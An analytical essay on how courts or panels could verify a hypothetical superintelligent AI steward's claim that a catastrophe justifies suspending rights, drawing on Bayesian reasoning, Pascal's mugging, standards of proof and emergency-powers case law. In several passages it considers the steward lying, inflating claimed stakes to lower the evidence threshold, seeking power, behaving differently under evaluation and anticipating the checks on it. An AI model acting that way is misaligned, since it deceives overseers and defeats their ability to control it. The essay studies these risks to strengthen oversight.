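# Verifying a superintelligent steward's claim that a catastrophic emergency exists

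## What the steward claims and why people cannot simply check it

The *steward* is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that people have entrusted with protecting civilisation, on condition that it obeys rules safeguarding their rights. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for machines, treats superintelligence as hypothetical and defines it as an intellect that outstrips humans in almost all meaningful fields of activity. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on why a country needs people who understand mathematics, writes that it "may arrive soon, late, or never".

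The idea of such a guardian nevertheless has supporters. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records five speakers who expect superintelligent AI to help humanity survive threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, comes closest to defining the role. A constitution would limit the system to a stated domain, such as monitoring threats to human existence. Ordinary governments would keep every other power, people could suspend or dissolve the role, and its mandate would need regular renewal. Rost offers this as a test case for political theory and does not claim that anyone could or should build it. There is also no ready set of rules for such a system. The forum post *time to think about asi constitutions* objects that the written principles the AI company Anthropic has used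 to train its models mostly address near-term harms, and so give little guidance to a superintelligence.

### The exception for catastrophe

Normally, the steward's rules are flat prohibitions. It may not read people's messages or confine them to a district, even if doing so would make everyone slightly safer. But if a threat is grave and near enough, the steward may ask to suspend named rights for a stated time. The *emergency claim* is its assertion that such a threat exists. The *verifier* is whoever must accept or reject that claim, perhaps a court, a legislature or an expert panel.

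Moral philosophers call this structure threshold deontology. Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* finds two plausible replies to what Robert Nozick called "moral catastrophes", where keeping to the rule brings disaster. An absolutist keeps to the rule anyway, while a threshold deontologist keeps to it until the consequences become dire enough, and then chooses according to the consequences. Some versions fix the threshold, while others require a worse disaster to justify a graver wrong. The steward's rules would have to set a threshold somewhere, and it is notoriously difficult to say why it should be, for example, a thousand lives rather than nine hundred.

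The standard example in this literature involves a hidden nuclear device and an innocent person whose torture would save a thousand or a million others. Readers are told that the device exists, but a verifier must first work out whether it does.

International law has a similar rule for governments. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, lets a state depart from some of its duties in a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a guide to reading the treaty, list rights that no state may suspend "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation", including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought. Privacy and free movement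 are not on that list. The state has the burden of justifying its actions, and its own judgment of what the emergency requires is not conclusive.

Suppose the steward announces that a small group is days from releasing an engineered pathogen. It asks to suspend privacy and free movement in one city for 30 days so that it can search homes and communications and keep the group from leaving. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) explained why such a request might be reasonable. If some discovery made mass destruction easy, the threat of punishment would not deter everyone, and states might have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. They could have as little as hours or days of warning. Bostrom also described how the same surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and he did not say which consideration weighs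 more.

### Five parts of one claim

The steward's announcement sounds like a single statement. It contains five, and each of them can be false in its own way.

| Part of the emergency claim | In the example | One way it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The threat exists | A group has a working pathogen and means to release it | The group talks about an attack but has nothing that works |
| Its size | The release would be a catastrophe for the whole population | Hospitals could contain the outbreak |
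| How soon it strikes | The release is days away | The group needs another year |
| The suspension would avert it | Searches and closed roads in this city would stop the group | The group left the city last week |
| Nothing milder would | Ordinary warrants and arrests would fail | Police could arrest the members tonight |

The United Nations principles contain a legal counterpart for most of these. The danger must be actual or imminent, and an "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. It must affect the whole population, though it may affect only part of the territory, so in the pathogen case it matters a great deal whether the disease would spread beyond the city. The severity, duration and geographic reach of each measure must be strictly necessary, and no measure is strictly necessary if ordinary powers would be enough. The authorities must also assess each measure individually.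 The steward has asked for two, and it might have a good case for searching homes but a poor one for closing the roads. A verifier who assesses them together would miss that.

Separating the parts of the claim helps because some are harder to check than others. The verifier may be unable to tell whether the pathogen works. But judges and detectives have long experience assessing whether police with warrants could do the job, and if they conclude that police could, that is enough to reject the request, however frightening the rest is.

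The last two parts pose a separate difficulty because they compare a future that will happen with one that will not. Suppose the verifier agrees, the 30 days pass, and nobody falls ill. One would expect this whether the suspension worked or there had never been a pathogen. Unless the searches find the group or its laboratory, the steward's record looks the same in both cases. Rost argues more generally that a superintelligent authority would change the world so thoroughly that people would struggle to say how things would have gone without it.

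### Secrecy, incomprehension and interest

Three obstacles stand between the verifier and these five parts. Their remedies differ, so it is worth keeping them apart.

One is the *access gap*, where the verifier could understand the evidence but is not allowed or able to see it. Rost gives an example from criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its developer kept its workings a trade secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and researchers found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers given minimal information. The court still could not compel disclosure and instead required warnings to judges about the tool's limits.

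The steward would have better reasons for secrecy than a software vendor. It may need to protect an informant, or to withhold details that would help another group create the same threat. Bostrom also expects that some explanations could not be shared widely because they contain dangerous information. But a steward with no evidence could give the same reasons.

The *comprehension gap* is the verifier's inability to follow the evidence even with full access to it. Suppose the steward hands over months of purchases, messages and shipping records, along with the chain of inference that leads from them to the group. Rost thinks humans should expect not to follow such a chain. If a system's advantage comes from thinking in ways that people cannot, limiting it to human reasoning would remove that advantage.

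This seems slightly overstated, because checking a result is often easier than finding it. Park describes how, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about points in the plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed eighty years earlier. No human had found the disproof, but nine mathematicians published a verification of it the same day. The example may carry over only partly to the steward, because a mathematical proof contains all its evidence, whereas an argument about what a group is doing in a rented flat depends on facts outside the argument. As Park says, a valid proof can rest on false premises.

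Volume alone can also create a comprehension gap, even when experts could follow every step. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a paper on keeping people in charge of AI systems that do research, expects the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before its content exceeds expert understanding. More readers and more time would solve this problem, but a verifier with three days has neither, so it could not assess a million pages even if every page were readable. The same paper holds that approval without comprehension is meaningless. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that an inability to understand an advanced system may itself be useful information. For example, a panel that records "we could not follow the inference to the group's location" has identified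 where it needs another kind of evidence.

Park worries more about institutions that stop writing such things down. A system that is right often enough becomes indispensable, and the people formally in charge get used to decisions whose real logic they cannot access. Park holds that "the model said so" cannot end the discussion, and that someone must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out and whether it answered the question people asked. A fluent explanation is no substitute, since it can be persuasive without being valid. The steward would make this problem worse because, by the time it asks for the city, it may have given good warnings for years, and its overseers would be used to agreeing with it.

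The remaining obstacle is that the steward stands to gain the power it asks for. The history of human governments gives ample reason for suspicion. Rost points to the twentieth century, when emergency powers expanded beyond their original purposes and outlasted their original periods, and contrasts it with the Roman Republic, which limited its emergency dictators to six months and where Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rost also cites the political theorists Ferejohn and Pasquino, who observe that the mechanisms for ending such powers tend to be weaker than the mechanisms for granting them.

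An AI may have interests of this kind even if it does not want power for its own sake. Rost cites a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best strategies for many different goals tend to involve gaining and keeping power. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), a speculative proposal, identifies an AI's judgment that its own shutdown would harm humanity as the judgment most exposed to self-serving bias. Even without any ambition, the steward might lean towards raising the alarm because its makers trained it to prevent catastrophes and treated a missed catastrophe as far worse than a needless search.

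A court reviewing a secretive government's claim faces the access gap and the claimant's interest, but the judges could understand the documents if they had them. A superintelligent steward adds the comprehension gap, which Rost argues also weakens the other safeguards. A central bank that explains itself badly must still answer to legislators who can replace its leaders, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge its performance independently, so all the checks fail together when the overseers lose that ability.

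### Honest, mistaken, deceived or lying

Four quite different situations could lie behind the steward's announcement, and its words might be identical in all of them.

The steward may be honest and right. The group exists, the pathogen works and nothing short of the suspension will stop the release.

The steward may be honest but mistaken. It might, for example, read a sinister plan into a harmless pattern of purchases. Present-day AI agents already make errors that look plausible and are hard to check. One is "tool hallucination", described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), in which an agent invents a software tool or misreports what a real one returned. The paper cites evidence that efforts to improve models' reasoning have made the problem worse. A superintelligence may well have outgrown this fault, but it would still depend on sensors and records that can be wrong.

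Someone else may have deceived the steward. A rival of the supposed plotters, or an official who wants the city closed for his own reasons, could plant forged messages and invoices for the steward to find, and it would then reason correctly from false evidence.

Or the steward may be lying about whether the threat exists or how bad it is. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that superhuman agents might avoid open violations of the law while committing covert ones that people cannot easily notice. It adds that current agents often detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently because of it, which makes the evaluations less informative.

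The verifier should accept the emergency claim only if the steward is both honest and right, and no single check can rule out every other possibility. A perfect lie detector would catch a lying steward but not one that was mistaken or deceived. Measurements from instruments outside the steward's control could expose a mistake about the pathogen, and could also expose a forgery unless the forger had compromised those instruments. The steward's honesty and accuracy can also vary from one part of the claim to another. It might tell the truth about the group but lie about whether ordinary arrests would work, perhaps because it sincerely thinks that humans will dither. So the verifier has to check for dishonesty and error separately in each of the five parts.

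### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists who study proofs want a checking procedure to have two properties, which also apply to checking the steward's claim. A procedure has *soundness* if it rarely accepts a false claim, and *completeness* if it usually accepts a true claim that the claimant presents honestly. A verifier could achieve soundness without checking anything by rejecting every emergency the steward reports, or completeness by accepting every one.

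In the example, a failure of soundness would take away a city's residents' privacy and freedom of movement for a month because of a threat that didn't exist, and set a precedent for the next request. If completeness failed, people would reject a correct warning and the outbreak would happen. How rare each error has to be depends on how much harm it does and how probable such threats are.

Which error the verifier makes depends partly on how he responds to the access and comprehension gaps. A strict verifier, who rejects whatever he cannot see or follow, keeps soundness but gives up completeness, while a deferential one does the reverse. The burden of proof in the United Nations principles favours strictness, and there is a good argument for strictness when the claimant stands to gain. But the steward may be withholding its evidence because the evidence is dangerous, and a procedure with no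 safe way to show such material will reject some true claims even if the steward is honest.

Soundness is harder to secure against a liar than against an honest mistake, because the liar can study the procedure and prepare for it. Rost notes that a superintelligent agent could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge its record. A procedure that has caught every honest error for ten years may therefore offer little protection against the first lie. Completeness also depends on speed. If the group will release the pathogen on Friday, a court that accepts the steward's claim six weeks later has in practice rejected a true claim.

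## How much evidence the claim needs

A verifier who wants to avoid both kinds of error needs to calculate the probability that the threat is real, given the evidence so far, and the probability above which suspending rights would do more good than harm.

### From a claim to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

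odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance in any given month that a group like the one in the pathogen example exists. Suppose also that the steward reports 95% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the months without one. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 0.1%, or 950. Before the report, the odds that the group exists are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 950 gives odds of about 0.095, so the probability that the reported threat is real is about 8.7%.

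A count shows why the probability is so low even though the steward is rarely wrong. A million months would contain 100 real threats, and the steward would report 95 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms in the remaining months, so only 95 of its roughly 1,095 alarms would be genuine.

Suppose someone else samples the air around the suspected flat, and the result is 100 times more probable if the pathogen is there than if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 100 raises them from 0.095 to 9.5, a probability of about 90%. This multiplication is valid only if the test does not share the steward's errors.

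| Assumption changed | Probability after the steward's claim | After the claim and the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 90% |
| Threats arise in 1 month in 1,000 | 49% | 99% |
| Threats arise in 1 month in 100,000 | 0.9% | 49% |
| False alarms in 0.01% of quiet months | 49% | 99% |
| False alarms in 1% of quiet months | 0.9% | 49% |
| The steward reports only half of real threats | 4.8% | 83% |

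The steward's ability to spot real threats matters much less than the other two inputs. Even if it never missed one, its claim would raise the probability of an emergency to only 9.1%.

The most important inputs are the hardest to know. One threat in 10,000 months is one in about 830 years, and no record of engineered pathogens goes back that far. Ten years without a false alarm wouldn't establish the false alarm rate either, since a steward that raised false alarms in 1% of months would still have about a 30% chance of achieving that. The 0.1% also covers only honest mistakes. If the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that the steward would invent a threat this month, the steward's claim alone leaves the probability of a real threat below 1%.

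*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends acting on weaker evidence when the stakes are higher, addresses this sort of worry. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgment, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. That seems right, but it is also a reason to repeat the calculation with several sets of inputs and to be wary of a claim that holds up with only one of them.

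### When the probability is high enough

An 8.7% chance of catastrophe might still justify acting. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss it threatens, e the share of that loss the suspension would avert, and C the cost of the suspension in the same units. If the verifier refuses, the expected loss is p × L. If he agrees, the city pays C for certain and still faces whatever the suspension cannot stop, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Agreeing is better when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

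p > C / (L × e)

This derivation relies on expected utility theory, under which people should choose the option with the highest total value, after weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists unbounded value among the major challenges to it.

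Suppose the suspension does 1 unit of harm, the outbreak would do 20, and the suspension would avert half of the outbreak's harm. The threshold is 10%. The steward's claim alone leaves the probability of an outbreak just below that, and adding the air sample raises it well above. The fraction of harm averted, e, should count only what the suspension adds to milder measures. If ordinary warrants would avert 40% of the outbreak's harm while doing little harm themselves, the suspension averts only another 10%, and the threshold rises to 50%.

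The threshold falls towards zero as L grows, so a claimant with no better evidence can meet it by claiming a large enough disaster. If the steward says the outbreak would do 200 units of harm instead of 20, the threshold falls from 10% to 1%, and the steward's word is enough. At 20,000 units the threshold is 1 in 10,000, which is the assumed chance of such a threat in any month. Above that, the formula would justify suspending rights every month, even if the steward has made no claim. Giving rights more weight raises C, but a large enough L will still outweigh any finite C.

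### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the same difficulty as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal answers that he believes so large a promise even less. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected utility, hands over his wallet.

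Bostrom credits the name "Pascal's mugging" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose original version was closer to an emergency claim. In that version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The philosopher Martin Smith uses more familiar numbers in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, where a stranger says he will order a nuclear strike unless the victim hands over a wallet. If there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, and the strike would kill several billion people, then refusing leads to several expected deaths, and under the theory the victim should hand over the wallet.

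People have some reason to believe the steward, unlike the mugger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* holds that the mugging isn't really relevant to AI risk, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same is arguably true of 8.7%. But this also means that the steward doesn't have to exaggerate as much. The mugger needed quadrillions, while the steward in the example only had to multiply its estimate of the loss by ten, and it may be the only one able to make that estimate.

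One of several remedies philosophers have proposed for Pascal's mugging is to believe larger claims less. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects to Pascal's remark about the larger promise. But this remedy stops the mugging only if the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise. Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" along these lines. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it could penalise hypotheses probable enough to take seriously. Pathogens seem to support his objection. A disease that spreads easily might kill a million people or a hundred million, and the second outcome isn't a hundred times less likely just because it is a hundred times worse.

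Another remedy is to cap L, so that beyond some point a worse disaster counts the same. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of caps on bad outcomes, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. Petra Kosonen observes in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a survey of the debate, that a very high cap can still produce verdicts that look fanatical. In the example, a cap of 20,000 units would barely help.

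Alternatively, the verifier could reject any claim whose probability falls below a set minimum, whatever the stakes. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for treating very small probabilities as zero. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* adds that the evidence may be too coarse to determine such small probabilities at all, a reason that suits a verifier.

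One objection is that any particular minimum is arbitrary. Some people would set it by the background risks that everyone already runs, but Smith notes that these vary with time and place. He also raises the disjunction problem. Suppose the minimum is 1 in 15,000, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a wall contains asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. The risk of releasing asbestos is above the minimum, but the risk for each color is only 1 in 20,000 and could be ignored. A verifier could therefore justify a refusal by splitting the pathogen plot into an attack on the station and an attack on the airport, and a steward could reach the minimum by merging ten doubtful plots into one. Requiring each claim to name one group and one place could limit this, but it would also exclude some reasonable requests.

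Smith also thinks some risks are never small enough to ignore. For example, it would be wrong to point a randomly chosen revolver at an innocent person even if only one in a billion revolvers held a bullet. Pruss (2022) thinks the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities is that they add up over time. A verifier who ignored a monthly risk of 1 in 10,000 for a century would have about an 11% chance of ignoring at least one real threat.

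It would be hard to avoid all such problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who visits someone with one year left to live and offers a 99.9% chance of ten years instead. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by another 0.1%. Every trade looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person will almost certainly die that night. A theory must recommend such long shots, allow people to refuse an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. There is a matching trilemma for harms. Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive.

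A verifier can partly address this problem by also counting the risk of granting the steward's request. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss the worry that even dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the expected losses balance out. Granting the steward's request carries a more plausible risk, since the suspension may help the steward or whoever controls it to take power permanently. Let q be the chance of this, and suppose the loss would be about as large as L. Then C includes q × L, and the threshold cannot fall below q/e however large L becomes. If q is 1% and e is one half, that minimum is 2%. However, q is hard to estimate, and the steward could lower the minimum by describing a disaster much worse than tyranny.

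### The chance that the argument is wrong

When Pascal calls the mugger's story very improbable, the mugger replies that "we are all fallible". He has a point, and Ord and colleagues make it precise. If an expert's argument concludes that a catastrophe has a certain probability, this is really the probability *given that the argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

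P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The corrected estimate is about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

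One of their examples is a physics paper that supported the safety case for the RHIC, a particle collider. It used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that the machine would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the estimate itself. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, and nobody would be around to observe the opposite. The collider had run for five years before anyone noticed the flaw.

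Ord and colleagues mention that the effect also works in reverse, lowering very high estimates, which is the case that matters for the steward. Suppose the steward's argument gives a 99.99% probability that the group will release the pathogen. The argument has 30 steps, and the verifier thinks each has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. The chance that every step is sound is about 74%. If the argument fails and there is no other evidence, the verifier's estimate returns to 1 in 10,000. So P(X) is 0.9999 × 0.74 + 0.0001 × 0.26, or about 74%. With 300 steps, it would be about 5%. A superintelligence might make far fewer errors, but a verifier who cannot follow the steps cannot check this directly.

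A second argument can help if it does not depend on the first. If each has a 26% chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail only about 7% of the time. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of the Large Hadron Collider, another particle accelerator, for this approach. Its first argument was that any black holes the machine made would decay. The second was that if they did not decay, they could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that stable black holes could not do that. The third was that even if both of these claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes would consume the Earth too slowly to matter.

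The verifier's reasons for refusing could also be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at that collider below 1 in 10^40, and objects that the chance of error in such a figure is far larger than the figure itself. An expert panel that dismissed the steward's pathogen as a one-in-a-billion possibility would face the same objection. This makes the problem of unlimited stakes worse, because the steward can always name a larger disaster and the verifier cannot honestly keep lowering p to match.

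### Legal standards of proof

Courts already require different amounts of evidence for different intrusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) sets out the American scale.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that an officer can state, beyond a hunch | Stopping someone or patting down their clothing |
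| Probable cause | A "fair probability" of crime, which can be below 50% | Searches and arrests |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More probable than not | Many facts that affect a sentence |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Finding that a defendant broke the terms of pretrial release |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A firm conviction of guilt | Criminal conviction |

On this scale, the standard of proof rises with the severity of the government's proposed action. In the threshold formula, the required probability also falls as the claimed disaster grows. A legal standard that depended only on the intrusion would therefore set a minimum probability that the steward could not lower by describing a worse pathogen. Searching every home in a city is a greater intrusion than a single arrest, which suggests requiring at least clear and convincing evidence. This would reduce completeness,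 because if the formula's threshold is 10%, a verifier who insists on "highly probable" will refuse some requests that he should have granted.

Lawyers dispute whether these standards should be expressed as percentages. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), where police had found cocaine in a car and arrested all three occupants, the Supreme Court called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". In a survey cited by the legal scholar Kerr, 166 federal judges put probable cause anywhere from 10% to 90%, with an average of about 45%. The steward's unsupported claim, at 8.7%, would fall below the lowest of these. Professor McCauliff, who conducted the survey, drew the opposite lesson from the Court's and concluded that the ambiguity of the standards confuses the people who apply them and endangers the rights they protect.

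When certainty is stated as a number, others can check whether it is high enough. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016) describes a robbery case in the District of Columbia in which the certainty behind a guilty finding was only "seven or eight". The appeal court reversed the finding by two votes to one, partly because an earlier survey showed that judges expected more than 70 or 80% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Being able to make this kind of check might be an advantage when the claimant is a steward that wants more power.

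Kerr's own objection to numbers seems the most important one for the steward's case. When police ask for a warrant, they explain in a sworn affidavit why they suspect someone. The affidavit generally leaves out steps that produced no evidence, and always leaves out steps the police didn't take. Without this information, a judge cannot work out a meaningful probability. An emergency claim could have the same gap. If the steward examined ten thousand groups for suspicious purchases and reported the one that matched, the match would be much weaker evidence than if it had examined only that group. The verifier needs to know what else the steward looked for before he can give its evidence a likelihood ratio.

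## How courts have tested whether an emergency exists

Governments have long claimed emergencies in order to gain powers they would not otherwise have, and people have often asked courts to stop them. A judge in such a case can ask three questions:

- *Meaning*: what do the words of the emergency law require? For example, does an "invasion" need an army?
- *Fit*: if everything the government describes really happened, would it meet that requirement?
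- *Truth*: did it happen?

Judges can use the law and the government's own statement to decide what counts as an emergency and whether the claimed facts would qualify, but they need evidence to decide whether those facts are true. In the pathogen case, they would ask what the steward's rules count as a catastrophe, whether a group about to release a working pathogen would qualify, and whether such a group exists. The comprehension gap mostly affects the last question.

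### Taking the stated facts as given

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the American president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". Presidents had used it three times, in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against Venezuelan members of the gang Tren de Aragua, which he said was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government.

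Detainees in Texas sued, and in September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. The majority opinion in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, by Southwick (2025), relied on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), in which the Supreme Court refused to review the president's view that the war with Germany had outlasted the fighting. The justices thought judges had "neither technical competence nor official responsibility" for such matters, but they let judges interpret the Act. Southwick concluded that the panel had to accept all the president's findings about events, including his finding, which the detainees disputed, that Venezuela's government directed the gang.

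The panel then defined an invasion as an act of war in which a military force, belonging to or directed by another country, enters with hostile intent. It defined a predatory incursion as a smaller act that still required armed forces of some size and cohesion under a foreign government's direction. The judges compared each of the president's findings with these definitions. He had found mass illegal migration, but not that the migrants were an armed, organised force. The judges accepted that the gang used drug trafficking as a weapon, but reasoned that an enemy's attempt to sicken Americans in 1798 would not have been an invasion. The proclamation also mentioned "irregular warfare", but the panel would not defer to that label because the proclamation gave no facts to support it.

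This method would suit a court that cannot follow the steward's reasoning. Suppose the steward reports that a group has bought laboratory equipment and read about pathogens, and calls this an imminent release. A judge could accept all the reported facts and still rule that they do not meet the court's definition of an emergency. But the method does not protect against a claimant who lies about the facts, since anyone who has read the definition knows which facts to allege. Such a lie would also be harder to detect than a president's false claim of an invasion, because people would notice that there was no army but not that a rented flat contained no pathogen.

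The full Fifth Circuit vacated the panel's ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and in August 2026 it dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction. Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, explained that the government had by then removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, and no court had certified the wider group they hoped to represent, so an order could no longer help anyone in the case. Judge Ho agreed, but would also have upheld the proclamation, because he thinks judges must defer when a president declares an invasion. Seventeen months after the proclamation, the Fifth Circuit had no ruling in force on whether an invasion had occurred. A 30-day suspension of rights could easily end before a court ruled on it.

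### Asking whether the facts are true

Trial judges were much less deferential in the National Guard cases. The Guard's part-time soldiers normally serve under state governors. A federal law lets the president take command of them if there is an invasion or a rebellion, or if he cannot enforce federal law with the "regular forces". President Trump used it in October 2025 to send troops to Illinois, saying that violent groups were mounting a "coordinated assault" on federal facilities. Much of the trouble was at an immigration processing centre in Broadview, a village near Chicago.

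Illinois and Chicago sued, and Judge April Perry blocked the deployment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Trump*, she rejected the argument that the dispute was a "political question", a matter courts leave to the elected branches. She then had to choose between two accounts of the same protests.

According to the local police, the crowds were typically smaller than 50 and never exceeded 200. The police knew of no occasion when protesters had stopped a federal vehicle from entering or leaving. On 4 October, the day the president declared that the situation "cannot continue", there were about 30 protesters, and federal officers did not have to intervene. Federal officials described far more violence. In *Opinion and Order* (Perry, 2025), the judge accepted that there had been vandalism and some assaults, but concluded that the officials' "perceptions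 are not reliable".

She had several reasons. Two officials had cited arrests of armed protesters without mentioning that grand juries had refused to indict at least three of the people arrested, the kind of omission Kerr worried about in police affidavits. A third official had wrongly stated that an agency wanted troops to guard the federal courthouse, and later corrected this. In emails to the state police, Homeland Security had also called the weekend of the president's order "great thus far", which fitted the police account better than the officials' account. JURIST's *Chicago judge temporarily blocks National Guard deployment in Illinois* (2025) quotes her oral finding that there was "no credible evidence" of a danger of rebellion.

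Oregon brought a similar case. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Federalization of National Guard Troops* records that the state sued on 28 September over the deployment of 200 troops to Portland and won a temporary order six days later. Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, accepted that she owed the president great deference but found his decision "simply untethered to the facts". She ruled against the government again in November, after a short trial.

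In *Trump v. Illinois* (23 December 2025), the Supreme Court kept the Illinois deployment blocked based on its reading of the statute, and the majority expressly left open whether courts can review a president's findings. The majority thought "regular forces" probably referred to the military, while the government had argued that it meant civilian officers. Under the majority's reading, the president had to be unable to enforce the laws even with the military, and he had not identified any authority to use the military for that purpose in Illinois.

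Justice Alito, dissenting, thought courts probably could not review the president's judgment that an emergency existed. He cited *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about a militiaman who ignored a call-up in the War of 1812, in which the Court held that the president's judgment was conclusive. He also disputed Perry's findings, saying that nobody had shown the officials knew about the grand juries and that she had set aside uncontested reports, including those of more than 30 injured officers and a federal vehicle boxed in by ten others. He added that the police might be able to keep order but unwilling to do so.

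Some of this seems fair, since an omission is weak evidence of dishonesty if the person did not know what he was leaving out. But Alito counted only two reasons for her disbelief and did not include the emails. They were probably her best evidence, because the department wrote them before it had a case to win.

The South Korean Constitutional Court also examined the facts, and its ruling removed a president from office. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted within hours to end it. The constitution permits martial law in war, armed conflict or a comparable national emergency. Yoon argued that the opposition had paralysed the state by impeaching officials and cutting his budget, and that there were suspicions of election fraud. In April 2025 all eight judges rejected these justifications. They held that a crisis must exist objectively, whatever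 the president believes, and that he could have dealt with these disputes by ordinary political and legal means. The judges had the advantage of ruling four months later on events that had mostly taken place in public.

### Accepting the emergency but rejecting the measure

In the Belmarsh case of 2004, the British government lost even though the country's highest court largely deferred to it on whether an emergency existed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament had allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if they could not deport them. Several detainees were held in Belmarsh prison in London. To pass the detention law, the government had suspended part of its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows such suspensions on much the same terms as the United Nations covenant.

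Eight of the nine House of Lords judges accepted that there was an emergency threatening "the life of the nation". Lord Bingham called the question largely political and gave the government's view great weight. Lord Scott accepted that view with serious doubts, and recalled the faulty intelligence that had preceded the invasion of Iraq. Only Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He did not deny that terrorists could kill many people, but he thought the nation would survive. His objection concerned the meaning of "the life of the nation" more than the facts.

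The majority then compared the government's account of the threat with its response. Some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, but the law did not allow ministers to detain them. The foreign suspects were free to leave for any country that would take them, where they could presumably go on plotting. The judges concluded that the detentions were discriminatory and that the emergency did not strictly require them. Seven months later, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, which showed that the threat was real. Three of the four bombers had been born in Britain, so a law aimed at foreigners would not have stopped them.

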